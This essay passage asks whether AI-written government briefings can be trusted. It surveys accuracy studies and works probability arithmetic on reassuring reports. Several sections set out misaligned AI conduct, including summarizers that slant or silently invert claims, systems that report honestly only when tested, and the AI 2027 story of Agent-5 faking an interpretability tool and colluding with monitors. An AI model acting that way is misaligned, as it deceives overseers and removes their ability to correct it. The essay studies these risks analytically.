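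AI can also produce more work than people can review. Bowkis and colleagues expect safety assessments to draw on much larger bodies of evidence, with more hidden links between the pieces, and reviewers to come under pressure to hurry. Even if each briefing stays at two pages, an office can send more of them. An official who clears 12 notes in an eight-hour day has 40 minutes for each, but only ten if there are 48. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which discusses AI companies' own research, points out that automation could also free people to do more checking, though in practice they might spend the time developing more powerful systems. A department could likewise use the time it saves to write more notes.

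The remaining reason hardly applies to ordinary briefings. Bowkis and colleagues think that making a superintelligent system safe may require arguments that people can't follow, perhaps because the arguments rely on concepts that people don't have. A minister can follow the argument about fluctuating illnesses once she sees the table. This reason would matter for a briefing on the safety of a very advanced AI system.

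A bigger difference between alignment research and ordinary government is what happens after a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues accept that in most fields, later work or events expose errors that reviewers missed. They think alignment can't rely on this, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. A minister who wrongly extends the fraud-check trial will probably hear about it from appeals, complaints and perhaps a court, and she can then stop it. Claimants would be harmed in the meantime, but only to a limited extent.

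Some decisions can't be corrected afterwards, such as the decision to invade Iraq. Others can be corrected only if the bad news reaches the minister. If the model that wrote the briefing also summarises the appeals and complaints, it may leave out the same thing again.

### Choosing the question

One argument from within American intelligence is that a model can cause harm before the analysis begins. Analysts can now ask a model to suggest hypotheses or set out the options, so its answers influence which explanations anyone considers.

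Suppose the official with the 400 pages starts by asking a model what the minister needs to know about extending the trial. The model lists cost, overall accuracy, legal risk and the supplier's record. He then reads the file himself with these four headings in mind and writes every word of the note. He may pass over the table about fluctuating illnesses because it doesn't fit under any of them. Somebody who checked the note against the file would still find every sentence true.

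A note that a person writes using questions from a model still counts as a staff briefing. If models come to supply the questions behind most staff work, a minister can't avoid their influence by asking for a note that a person wrote.

Human colleagues also influence one another's questions, and the Iraq analysts mistook a reasonable hypothesis for a fact without using AI. The worry is that the same model can influence analysts in every office and at each stage of their reasoning. It may steer them towards the most common interpretation, even though their professional standards ask them to air dissenting ones. Not every agency accepted that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium. Such disagreement depends on people starting from different assumptions, and it may become rarer if a model gives them all the same ones. Junior analysts who take their questions to a model may also miss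 some of the arguments with senior colleagues that would have taught them to judge evidence.

Agencies could require analysts to record which prompts they used and what the model contributed. A reviewer could then see that the four headings came from a model, but would still have to think of the missing fifth heading without help from the record.

### How reports could stay reassuring while leaders lose control

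A misaligned summarizer is an AI system that slants its reports to serve ends its readers would reject. People who fear such systems often describe a world in which leaders keep receiving good news while losing the ability to change course. Some present this as an argument and others as a story, and the two should be treated differently as evidence.

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which prompted Hanson's reply about agency failure, makes an argument and illustrates it with short stories. It starts by observing that trial and error works best for goals we can measure quickly. It is easier to find out what persuades someone than what helps her discover the truth, and easier to make her feel less uncertain than to add to her knowledge. A developer who trained a briefing tool on ministers' satisfaction would be optimising it to persuade them and make them feel less uncertain.

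Christiano thinks machine learning will widen this gap. He imagines law enforcement that aims for fewer complaints and a greater sense of security, and eventually achieves both by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. People can fix such problems for a while by noticing them and choosing better measures. But as the systems grow more complicated, the problems become too hard for unaided people to fix, so they hand the work to machines that also pursue something easy to measure. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

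Christiano also raises the possibility that training produces some systems that want power, though this half of the argument doesn't depend on it. Training tries out huge numbers of possible systems and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence would also score well, because doing its job well is a good way to gain influence. Early on it would make itself useful and look harmless, for instance by giving sensible policy advice so that more people consult it. Overseers who gave more responsibility to systems that seemed trustworthy would then be rewarding systems for appearing trustworthy, whether or not they were.

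Christiano argues that this could happen, but he doesn't claim to know how often training would produce such systems. He also sees reason for hope, because training changes systems gradually and so might instil roughly the right aims before a system becomes clever enough to benefit from pretending. In the comments under the post, he wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

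In the same comments, Carl Shulman quoted an older text in which Christiano discussed an AI that tries to make its sensors show good things happening. The AI can either improve the world or tamper with what the sensors receive, and tampering may be much easier. Christiano replied that most ways of corrupting a sensor pass through intermediate steps, and that a weaker AI could recognise hints of corruption in them, at least until quite late. That may be right for a camera, which somebody has to break into. But a summarizer can control what a minister sees by leaving out a table. Honest summarizers also leave things out routinely, so the omission may give no hint of corruption.

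*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their governments without any AI system scheming against them. Governments serve people's interests partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and carry out orders, and those people can refuse. As AI takes over the work, governments need them less. Politicians might still make the decisions, but they would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. We can question human officials and hold them to account, but an AI system's advice may be too complex for people to review without using yet more AI.

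Each step on this path looks like an improvement to whoever takes it, since the machine is cheaper or faster than the person it replaces. Leaders could therefore receive accurate, reassuring reports that crime is down, tax revenue is up and public services are quicker. Those reports would leave out the problem, because the usual statistics don't measure how far people can still influence what their government does. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring this directly, for example by tracking AI's role in forming policy and how complex legislation has become.

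*Gradual Disempowerment* rests on assumptions that a sceptic can dispute. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such accounts, points out that both assume AI will keep advancing without interruption. If a government lost access to better systems for ten years, or became alarmed and rehired its officials, it would have time to notice what had happened.

*AI 2027* is a fictional story with footnotes explaining the guesses and doubts behind it. Researchers at an American company, OpenBrain, suspect that its most capable system, Agent-4, is working against them. They take their evidence to an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. Other staff answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The committee votes 6 to 4 to carry on.

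Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 understands what evidence would make the committee stop and makes sure it never appears. It also produces impressive evidence in its own favour, including a tool that is supposed to reveal what a model is thinking. The tool passes every test but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. The older AI systems that do the monitoring are either too weak to follow what is happening or colluding with Agent-5. Within months, Agent-5 is a trusted adviser to most senior officials.

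In this story, oversight first fails even though the human briefing is good. The worried researchers are right, and they present their case to the committee, which has the power to act but has other priorities. Better staff work would not have changed the committee's fear of China. Agent-5 makes oversight worse because, with it, the committee never gets a second warning.

AI Futures Project thinks it quite plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4 at all, but it also wrote another ending. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), also by AI Futures Project, recalls that in that version the company learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. A story can help us see how the steps might fit together, but not how likely they are, and each added detail makes the exact sequence less likely. Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, worried that a vivid story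 about one risk would lead readers to think it was the only one.

### How much a reassuring report is worth

Most ministers will never be briefed by an AI like Agent-5, so it helps to work out how much a small chance of a misaligned summarizer should worry them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a programme has a serious problem. If it has one, staff still report "no problem" 20% of the time, because they miss it or play it down. If it has none, they report "no problem" 95% of the time and raise a false alarm the other 5%.

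Out of 1,000 such programmes, 100 have a problem, and staff wrongly reassure the minister about 20 of them. They rightly reassure her about 855 of the other 900. So if she gets a reassuring report, the probability of a problem is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.20}{0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.90 \times 0.95} = \frac{20}{875} \approx 2.3\%$$

The report was useful, since it cut the probability from 10% to 2.3%.

Now suppose a summarizer writes "no problem" 95% of the time, whether or not there is one. She would get reassuring reports on 95 of the 100 bad programmes and 855 of the 900 good ones. After a reassuring report, the probability that a programme is bad is 95 out of 950, or 10%, the same as before she read it. Nine out of ten of these reports are true, so she could use the summarizer for a long time and find it reliable.

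In practice she wouldn't know which kind of summarizer she had. Say there is a 5% chance that it tends to reassure, and that otherwise it is as good as her staff. If this chance is the same whether or not the programme has a problem, the summarizer says "no problem" about 23.75% of bad programmes (0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 95%). After a reassuring report, her probability that the programme has a problem is about 2.7%, barely higher than with staff.

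The sceptic can also suppose that a well-behaved summarizer would miss only 10% of problems, half as many as staff. The same 5% risk would then leave her at about 1.6%, and the AI would do better than her staff until the chance of getting a misaligned one reached about 12%. For a briefing on hospital waiting lists, then, a small chance of a misaligned summarizer is a weak reason to prefer staff.

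The result is different when the briefing is about the summarizer itself. Suppose the minister wants to know whether the model that writes her briefings is misaligned, and the probability is again 10%. If there is a problem, the summarizer is misaligned and reports "no problem" 95% of the time. It reports "no problem" just as often when there is none, so reassuring reports leave her at 10%, however many she receives. How good the summarizer is when well behaved no longer matters, because in the cases she worries about it is misaligned.

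Many cases lie in between. The briefing might concern another system from the same developer, so that whatever went wrong in training one could have gone wrong in the other. What she needs to know is how likely the summarizer is to be misaligned *if there is a problem*:

| Chance that the summarizer is misaligned if there is a problem | Probability of a problem after a reassuring report |
|---|---|
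| 0% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 2.7% |
| 25% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 6.3% |
| 100% | 10% |

These numbers are invented, and an office could easily expose a summarizer that ignored the facts by giving it a file with a known problem and checking whether the summary mentioned it. But a system that could recognise such tests would report honestly in them and reassure in real use, which is Christiano's point about rewarding systems for seeming trustworthy. Finding out whether any current model distorts its reports this way would take evidence, which the arithmetic does not provide.

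The plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine consists largely of AI reporting on AI. Each generation of systems helps produce the evidence that the next one is safe, so if the first system is scheming, it could undermine the whole series. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* describes a similar dependence, in which overseers use AI to keep pace with AI. This works as long as they can catch and correct any tendency of the AI not to cooperate. If they fall behind, they lose the tools they were using to keep up.

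A minister could end up in the same position without anyone planning it. Her office might receive a long technical report on the safety of a new model, and an aide might ask the office's AI tool for a one-page summary. If the tool runs on that model or a closely related one, the last rows of the table may apply to her.

### Departments report on themselves too

The sceptic can fairly reply that governments have always had this problem. The officials who run the benefit trial also write the note about whether it is going well. American intelligence agencies told the president how good their own sources were. The arithmetic is the same whoever does the reporting. If a department denies 60% of its own failures, a reassuring report lowers the minister's estimate of the chance that the trial is failing only from 10% to 6.6%. If it denies 95% of them, she learns as little as she would from the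 misaligned summarizer.

Governments have coped, more or less, by getting information from other sources. Auditors, courts, journalists and opposition politicians all look into departments, and they don't share the department's interest in looking good. People within a department also have different views and interests, so a lawyer may refuse to clear a false statement, or a junior official may leak a memo. In *AI 2027*, the public first hears about Agent-4 because a human whistleblower goes to the newspapers. *AI 2027* also notes that the many copies of Agent-4 have far fewer internal factions than any human organisation.

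Sceptics can add that AI systems are in some ways easier to inspect than officials. Chan and colleagues observe that AI systems produce extensive logs and written reasoning as they work, and that companies can monitor them continuously, which people wouldn't accept. Auditors have no similar record of the thoughts an official discarded. If overseers used these advantages, a model's report on itself might deserve more trust than a department's report on itself.

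However, the logs can be far too long for people to read. The natural solution is to have a model summarise them, which leaves the overseers relying on an AI-written summary again. This can still work if they have separate reason to trust that model. But Christiano expects that people will eventually have to automate their defences against influence-seeking systems, and that training will push those defences towards seeking influence too.

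The reply about departments shows that self-reporting is normal, and that it is bearable when other people can contradict the report. But it leaves open whether they will still have their own view of the facts once auditors, journalists and the minister's own advisers all use similar models to read the files.

Hanson's best-known example has the same gap. In a passage that Stuart Armstrong quotes in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing agents to help run the kingdom, and doubts that the child would do worse on average with smarter ones. He may be right, but a child who can't judge the agents' work depends on someone else to report it when one of them steals, and a human court usually has a rival eager to do that.

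## Which briefings are more accurate

The sceptic's case depends on models writing briefings at least as accurately as officials do. Researchers have tested this by giving people and models the same writing task and grading the results. Staff scored much higher in the early tests, and the later results are mixed. But the tests graded quite different things, so a briefing can do well on one and fail another.

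### What "accurate" can mean

The simplest requirement is that each sentence is true to its source. "The system wrongly flagged 4% of honest claimants" meets it, because that is the figure in the evaluation. "The system wrongly flags 4% of honest claimants" is less well supported, because the present tense turns the result of one trial into a general claim. Anyone can check this by comparing the sentence with the relevant page of the source.

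A note can contain only true sentences and still leave out the 16% figure for people with fluctuating illnesses. Judging what the note should include is harder than checking whether each sentence is true, because it requires knowing the whole file and what this minister would want from it. Two good officials could disagree about whether the claimants' letters belong in the note.

The ultimate test of a briefing is whether it helps the minister make a better decision. Suppose one note gives the figure for fluctuating illnesses as 15% when the annex has 16%. The mistake is harmless because she would exempt those people either way. Another note gives the correct figure, but in the last line of page two. She misses it and extends the trial unchanged. To measure this, researchers would have to give different notes to similar readers, compare their decisions, and have some way to judge which were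 better.

### The trials of 2024

The best-known test took place at the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's corporate regulator. Amazon Web Services ran it in January and February 2024 with Meta's Llama2-70B model. The model and ten ASIC staff summarised the same five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms, according to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*, relaying Crikey. The summaries had to pick out mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation.

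Five ASIC employees graded the summaries without being told that AI had written some of them, though three said afterwards that they had suspected it. The staff summaries scored 61 points out of 75 (81%) and the AI's scored 35 (47%) (Information Age, *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial*, 2024). Staff scored higher on all five submissions. That is a small sample, but if staff and the AI had been equally good, staff would have won all five only about once in 32 tries. This is decent evidence that Llama2-70B, as Amazon had set it up, was worse at this task.

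In comments quoted in interest.co.nz's *The Australian Securities and Investment Commission assessed if GenAI is good at*, the assessors criticized the AI summaries for false statements and for poor choices about what to include. One summary contained analysis that wasn't in the document. Another wrongly treated legal professional privilege as a conflict-of-interest issue. One opened with a minor recommendation about government procurement, which wasn't the focus of the submission, and another missed the firm's central point. The assessors thought such summaries could create more work, because somebody would have to check them against the originals.

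A Senate committee heard a more reassuring account of the trial than Amazon's draft report gave. ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, told the committee in May 2024 that the AI's summary "wasn't misleading, but it was bland", though he may have had one particular summary in mind. The draft report, which became public in September, recorded misleading information in some of the summaries, as Information Age pointed out.

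We can't infer much about current models from these results. The testers spent only a week tuning Llama 2 and its instructions, and a newer version had replaced it by the time the report came out. Llama 2 could take in about 4,000 tokens at once, or some 3,000 words, so longer submissions had to be split up. One of Redbox's models could take in a million tokens. A model with that capacity may still omit a table from an annex, but we can't use Llama 2's results to estimate how often.

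Safaei and Longo (2024), in *The End of the Policy Analyst*, ran a test closer to ministerial work. (Justin Longo is an academic, not the ASIC chair.) They compared briefing notes written by people, notes written by AI, and AI drafts edited by a person. Two panels of retired senior public servants graded the notes, and only one panel knew that AI had been involved. Safaei and Longo concluded that the AI couldn't produce useful policy briefings on its own, but that its notes might usefully supplement analysts' work.

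The article came out in March 2024, but the experiment is probably much older. Safaei (2021) described the same three kinds of note and the same two panels in a master's thesis of the same name. The thesis's keywords include GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 could handle about 1,000 tokens, or roughly two pages of text, so it could have processed the finished note for the minister but not the file behind it. If the article reports the thesis experiment, that experiment tested technology from well before ChatGPT.

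A third early study, *Man vs. Machine* (Keenan, Koo and colleagues, 2024), tested how readers responded to AI writing but did not measure its accuracy. It used ten research papers on food and farming that already had a blog post by a person, and GPT-4 wrote a second post about each. Each of 366 readers in eleven countries saw one post and was randomly told that people or an AI had written it. Readers rated the AI's posts lower, but not when they knew an AI had written them. They were about equally likely to say they would use the research whichever post they had read.

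Keenan and colleagues nevertheless call the AI's posts "objectively of higher quality", by which they mean easier to read according to a standard formula based on word and sentence length. A sentence like "Error rates in the trial were low" would score very well on that formula whether or not it was accurate. The researchers checked the AI's posts for glaring errors and found none, but they didn't compare how faithfully the two sets of posts reported the papers.

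### Results from 2025 and 2026

The clearest evidence that AI summaries are less faithful than human ones comes from Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee's *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025). They checked 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from ten models for conclusions broader than those in the originals. A typical overgeneralisation turns "the treatment worked in these patients" into "the treatment works". The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

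Five times the odds is less than five times the probability. If 10% of human summaries overgeneralised, odds 4.85 times as high would mean about 35% of AI summaries did, which is still a large gap. Asking the models to be accurate didn't solve the problem, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. All the models tested are now out of date, but the decline in newer models is a reason not to assume that later ones have fixed the problem.

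Colby, Okwara and colleagues (2025), in *PolicyPulse*, looked at selection instead. Their tool uses a language model to find themes in Reddit discussions, and they checked how many themes from two authoritative reports it found. It found 11 of 15 on climate change and 16 of 19 on children and social media. The model may have overlooked the missing themes, or nobody on Reddit may have raised them, so these figures don't show how well a model would select from a minister's file.

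In the same study, 11 policy researchers spent 10 to 15 minutes on one topic with the tool and the same time on another with their usual methods. They found two more themes on average with the tool, but Colby and colleagues report that the participants thought its data quality needed work. A longer list of themes is useful at the start of research, but a briefing writer then has to discard most of them, and the study didn't test that step.

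*Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2025) compared briefs by 13 models with 85 published briefs that turn a scientific paper into advice for policymakers. In expert-reviewed examples, the models left out key findings or methods, invented numbers and causal claims, wrote too technically, and made vague recommendations. However, the scoring treats the human brief as the correct answer, so a model can't get credit for including something important that the human left out. The human writers had also done the research themselves and presumably knew it far better than an official with a day to read 400 pages, so their briefs are a harder standard than ordinary staff work.

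AI has done much better when experts choose between two finished pieces of work. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers tasks from 44 occupations, including law and financial analysis. Professionals in each field compare a model's work with an experienced colleague's, without knowing which is which. At launch, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. By December, OpenAI was reporting 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so the figure for late 2026 is probably higher.

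OpenAI has an interest in these results, although it published a first round that a competitor won. For briefings, a bigger problem is that the task-setter supplies the instructions and the files, whereas an official often has to work out what the question is. The graders also choose the piece they prefer overall. Experts comparing two clear notes on the benefit trial will mark one down for omitting the 16% only if they look through the annex or the other note mentions it.

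Outsiders can later compare share analysts' work with events. For *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), a team at the bank JPMorganChase collected 100 professional reports from two research firms, covering 25 large American companies over two quarters. The team then had four AI research agents, from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Perplexity, write reports on the same companies at about the same dates. The study dates from April 2026, but the agents ran on 2025 models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

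GPT-5 graded the quality of the writing and reasoning. In a trial run on eight companies it had agreed with human experts on 80% of comparisons, against 54% and 31% for two other candidate judges. The main results are for one of the two firms, Firm A:

| Measure | Firm A's analysts | The four AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality grade (1 to 4) | 2.84 | 2.02 to 2.31 |
| Error in revenue forecasts | 10.6% | 18.7% to 24.7% |
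| Error in free cash flow forecasts | 51.9% | 9.5% to 18.5% |
| Buy or sell advice right after 3 months | 64.5% | 51.4% to 72.7% |
| Buy or sell advice right after 6 months | 53.3% | 61.8% to 76.9% |
| Average excess of target price over actual price after 6 months | 3.6% | 4.3% to 25.1% |

The human analysts wrote better reports than the AI agents and forecast revenue more accurately. They also scored higher on checks of whether individual claims could be verified, according to Haque and colleagues. But after six months, all four agents had a better record than the analysts on buy-or-sell recommendations.

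Firm A's narrow overall lead in forecasting also depends on how the results are weighted. Across all measures, the study reports an average error of 17.1% for Firm A and 17.5% for Grok, the best agent. A simple average of the six published rows puts Grok ahead, at 17.1% to Firm A's 18.3%. The study's averages are presumably weighted by the number of forecasts in each row, which is reasonable. The result is close mostly because the analysts forecast cash flow badly. Without those forecasts, Firm A is well ahead.

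I would also treat the buy and sell figures with caution. Firm A wrote at most 50 of these reports, and the calculation leaves out any that advised holding the shares. Even with all 50, a success rate of 53% would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Rising prices also make an adviser who recommends buying everything look skilled, and all four agents were more optimistic about prices than Firm A was. I would conclude only that the better-written reports did not clearly lead to better advice, not that the agents gave better advice.

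Few of these studies measured more than one or two of the things a briefing has to get right:

| Study | Are the sentences true to the source? | Did the writer select the right things? | Did readers decide better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIC trial | In assessors' comments | Yes, mainly for items staff had specified | No |
| Safaei and Longo | Only within experts' overall grades | Only within experts' overall grades | No |
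| Keenan and colleagues | No | No | No, only whether they planned to use the research |
| Peters and Chin-Yee | Yes, for overgeneralisation | No | No |
| Colby and colleagues | No | Yes, for themes | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Yes | Yes, against an expert's brief | No |
| GDPval | Only within experts' preferences | Only within experts' preferences | No |
| Haque and colleagues | Yes | Partly, in the quality grades | No, but they scored the advice itself |

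### Nobody has measured the decisions

Intelligence work has the same gap. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies, mostly on using AI to gather and analyse publicly available information. It found that "No paper evaluates decision quality outcomes", meaning that none tested whether people who get AI-assisted intelligence make faster, more accurate or better-calibrated decisions. The review came out in July 2026, about three months after the CIA disclosed its first AI-generated report.

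Even basic errors have received little attention. More than 20 of the studies named hallucination, in which a model generates made-up information, as a concern. Only one measured its rate in a complete open-source intelligence system, which was 4%. Palmieri and colleagues regard that as a best case, since the system worked from a curated set of documents and nobody has tested it against deliberately planted falsehoods.

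Their review also includes two tests that seem to contradict each other. In one, GPT-4o answered 91% of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity correctly, while 30 human experts averaged 72%. The other followed the steps of a real analyst's job, from sorting 488 articles to drafting a report on a threat. None of the models wrote reports on the complex cases that analysts would accept. They had trouble distinguishing attackers who use similar methods and saying how confident a reader should be. The models in both tests are now old, but the contrast is still a good reason not to treat exam scores as evidence about briefings.

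There is even less evidence on foreign policy. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened almost 80,000 research records and found 12 papers that evaluated AI for foreign policy. Seven used games such as Diplomacy, and five were about real-world statecraft. Pozniak and Sania screened mostly titles and abstracts, and governments may have run secret tests, so there could well be more evidence than these 12 papers. Palmieri and colleagues also chose their studies by hand, and someone else might have chosen a somewhat different set.

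Researchers have understandable reasons to avoid the question. A minister makes one decision about the trial, and nobody sees what would have happened if she had read a different note. She may also have good reasons to decide against the evidence, such as a conflicting promise to parliament. Pozniak and Sania suggest breaking the work into smaller tasks and comparing people alone, models alone and the two together. They would score, among other things, whether a text omits something and whether it keeps the caveats.

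An experiment on the benefit trial could work that way without anyone having to know the ideal decision. Researchers could give half of a group of officials the staff note and the other half the AI's, then ask what they would do about the trial. Because the researchers know about the table in the annex, they could count how many officials in each half asked about people with fluctuating illnesses. They could also let the officials question the writer, which would give both staff and AI a chance to add something they had left out.

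### Fewer errors, more harm

Suppose the sceptic turns out to be right about accuracy, and AI-written briefings contain far fewer errors. They could still do more harm if the errors that remain are costly ones that people rarely catch. The oversight-risk formula used a single average for all errors. To separate them, we can add up the harm from each type *i*:

$$\sum_i m_i \times (1-c_i) \times h_i$$

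One type of error is a slip, such as writing that the sample had 80 people when it had 90. Another is an omission, which leaves out something that would have changed the decision, such as the table. Suppose an uncaught slip costs £2,000 on average and an uncaught omission costs £500,000.

Suppose staff make 300 slips and 5 omissions in a thousand briefings. Colleagues catch 270 of the slips, and the other 30 cost £60,000. They also catch 3 of the omissions, perhaps because a lawyer remembers an annex that the briefing left out, and the remaining 2 cost £1 million. The uncaught errors cost £1.06 million in total.

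Now suppose a model makes only 30 slips, and people catch 27 of them. The other 3 cost £6,000. The model also makes 5 omissions, and people catch only 1 because nobody else has read the files. The other 4 cost £2 million. The model makes 35 errors compared with the staff's 305, but its errors do nearly twice as much harm.

I chose these numbers to make the point, and a sceptic could choose others. If the model made 2 omissions instead of 5, the total harm would be about £1.01 million even if nobody caught either of them, slightly less than with staff. A writer who makes fewer slips may well make fewer omissions too. That seems likely for people, since careful officials tend to be careful about everything, but it is less clear for models. In the share-analysis study, Grok had the lowest forecast error of the four agents but set the least accurate target prices.

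In this example, slips make up 98% of the errors in the staff's briefings but cause less than 6% of the harm, so a study that counted errors would mostly count slips. Measuring the rate of rare omissions takes a very large sample. To distinguish 5 omissions per thousand briefings from 2 per thousand, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 6,000 briefings of each kind. The ASIC trial used five submissions. Even a trial of 100 AI briefings with no serious omissions would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, six times the staff's rate in the example.

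Researchers could get round this by planting one fact that ought to change the decision in every test file, then checking whether each briefing includes it. About 200 briefings of each kind would be enough to distinguish a writer who includes it 90% of the time from one who includes it 80% of the time. The ASIC trial did something a little like this, since its assessors checked whether summaries had picked up the references to ASIC. But everyone knew to look for those references, whereas the official with the 400 pages doesn't know in advance to look for a table about fluctuating illnesses.

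## Whose interests a briefing serves

A department that leaves out five findings in a thousand briefings is more worrying if all five would have embarrassed it. Accuracy tests mostly count mistakes without recording whom they favour. A briefing can favour somebody's interests even when nobody's career is at stake. The sceptic overlooks this in expecting a model's mistakes to favour nobody because it has no job or promotion to protect.

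### Analysts who learn to stay silent

The case against staff briefings has probably grown stronger since 2025, at least in American intelligence. Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst, delivered the President's Daily Brief to the vice president and worked in the White House under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump. In *What They Want to Hear* (2026), she describes passing on a request in January 2025 to the National Intelligence Council, the intelligence agencies' most senior analytic body. The new administration wanted to know whether Venezuela's government had directed a criminal gang, Tren de Aragua, to invade the United States. A yes would have supported using a wartime law from 1798.

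The council concluded that it had not. According to Curlee, an aide to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, pressed the council's acting chair to "rethink" that conclusion. The chair refused, and Gabbard had him walked out of the building.

Curlee lists other penalties. On his first day, Trump revoked the security clearances of 51 former officers who had spoken about Russian election interference, and Gabbard revoked 37 more that August. Losing a clearance can end a career, because the work requires access to secrets. The administration also fired the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency over damage assessments that contradicted the president. Curlee thinks analysts have learned that staying silent is the safest way to keep their jobs.

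This testimony comes from one former official who is openly critical of the administration. The firings are public, but their effect on what analysts write is her inference, and nobody can count the warnings that analysts withheld. The administration says it is restoring objectivity. Curlee accepts that a CIA review found real problems in the assessment of Russia's role in the 2016 election, including a compressed timeline. Her main example also shows staff doing their job, since the council gave the White House an answer it didn't want.

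This kind of retaliation would not affect a model. But Curlee also describes leaders who signal the answer they want through their questions, or who pick the raw reports that suit them and ignore the analysis. Both methods would work on a model, perhaps better than on people. An aide could rerun a briefing with new instructions until he liked the result, without having to remove anyone.

When a model writes the briefing, there might also be no one to witness interference. Curlee recalls that in Baghdad in March 2005, a general sat down at her laptop an hour before speaking to the president and deleted a graph that showed attacks rising. She printed the altered version for him, but she could still describe the incident 20 years later. A log of the model's instructions might preserve the same evidence, if the office kept the log and somebody read it.

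### Summarising claims that the model treats as false

Developers train models to avoid spreading dangerous falsehoods and prejudice. This training can distort a summary, which is supposed to report what the source claims. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, measured the effect with 940 pairs of invented documents, averaging 264 words. The documents in each pair differ only in one claim, presented as the conclusion of a large study. One version agrees with what models treat as true, while the other contradicts it, for instance by reporting that the MMR vaccine causes autism.

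A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, even if it added a separate note disagreeing. All 22 checkpoints tested (versions of models saved at different stages of training) were less faithful when the claim contradicted what the model treated as true, by between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap. It faithfully summarised 99% of the documents that matched what it treated as true and 66.7% of those that contradicted it. In 311 pairs it was faithful only to the matching version, and in 7 pairs only to the contradicting one.

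How a summary departs from its source matters a good deal for oversight. A reader can easily see when the model refuses to summarise the document, or when it reports a claim and then corrects it. A minister who gets a refusal knows she needs to read the document or ask somebody else to.

Zahraei and colleagues call the worst departure silent inversion, in which the summary reports the opposite of what the source claims without saying so. One invented document concluded that same-sex parents raise psychologically damaged children. GPT-4o summarised it as a study that had found "no evidence" of such harm. A minister who read that summary might end up with a truer belief about families, but she would be wrong about what the document said and would lose a good reason to distrust whoever sent it.

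The table below covers the 386 pairs on safety topics, which include false health claims and stereotypes about social groups. Tulu-3 is an open model. In preference training, developers show a model pairs of answers and make the preferred answer more likely.

| Model | Faithful | Silently inverted | Other departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 70B before preference training | 90.9% | 6.2% | 2.9% |
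| Tulu-3 70B after preference training | 36.3% | 46.9% | 16.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.0% | 1.3% | 56.7%, mostly refusals |

The 42.0% combines Claude's results for misinformation and for social bias. Claude and the preference-trained Tulu-3 checkpoint were unfaithful about equally often on these topics. But readers would notice most of Claude's departures and miss most of Tulu-3's, so the two models would have very different catch rates (*c*) in the oversight-risk formula.

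Zahraei and colleagues suspect that preference training penalises faithful summaries of harmful claims. To test the role of safety training, they removed the safety examples from a smaller model's training data. Its gap on safety topics fell from 40.4 points to 32.9, so those examples explain less than a fifth of the gap. In another experiment, they rebuilt the preference data so that faithful summaries were preferred. This halved the overall gap, from 21.6 points to 10.7, though they didn't check whether the model got worse at anything else. This gives some support to the sceptic's reply that developers can change a model's behaviour directly, which no minister can do to an official.

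A department that buys a finished model can change only its instructions. Telling models to report what the document says, without correcting it, raised GPT-4o's faithfulness to the disagreeable documents from 78.6% to 96.1%. Claude's rose only from 66.7% to 75.5%, and five of the 15 models tested this way became less faithful. One of them, Gemma-3 12B, had often reported a claim and added a separate note that it was false. The instruction discouraged these notes because it forbade adding opinions.

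These numbers don't measure how often real briefings go wrong. Zahraei and colleagues made up the documents and wrote them to look authoritative. When they asked Claude to reason before summarising, it often correctly treated a document as fabricated. They also took only one output per document in each condition. Another model judged whether each summary was faithful, although it agreed with the majority of five human raters on all 100 cases they checked.

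The problem was milder with real documents. The researchers had seven models summarise 328 health-misinformation posts from Reddit. When the models summarised directly, between 37% and 46% of the summaries were unfaithful, but only 2 of 4,592 responses across all conditions silently inverted a claim. Most of the unfaithful summaries weakened the claim, as an official might by changing "proves" to "suggests".

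Zahraei and colleagues also argue that better models are less faithful. This holds within some model families but less clearly across them. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had smaller gaps than the largest Tulu-3 models.

For the note on the benefit trial, the risk is probably small. The gap was close to zero on contested political questions, where models have no firm answer, and they presumably have none about an error rate in an annex. The risk is greater when the evidence contradicts something widely accepted. Such evidence is usually wrong, but sometimes it is the first sign that the accepted view is mistaken. The study didn't compare the models with people, who also explain away what they don't believe. American analysts did this when Iraq said its aluminium tubes were for rockets.

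### Telling the reader what she wants to hear

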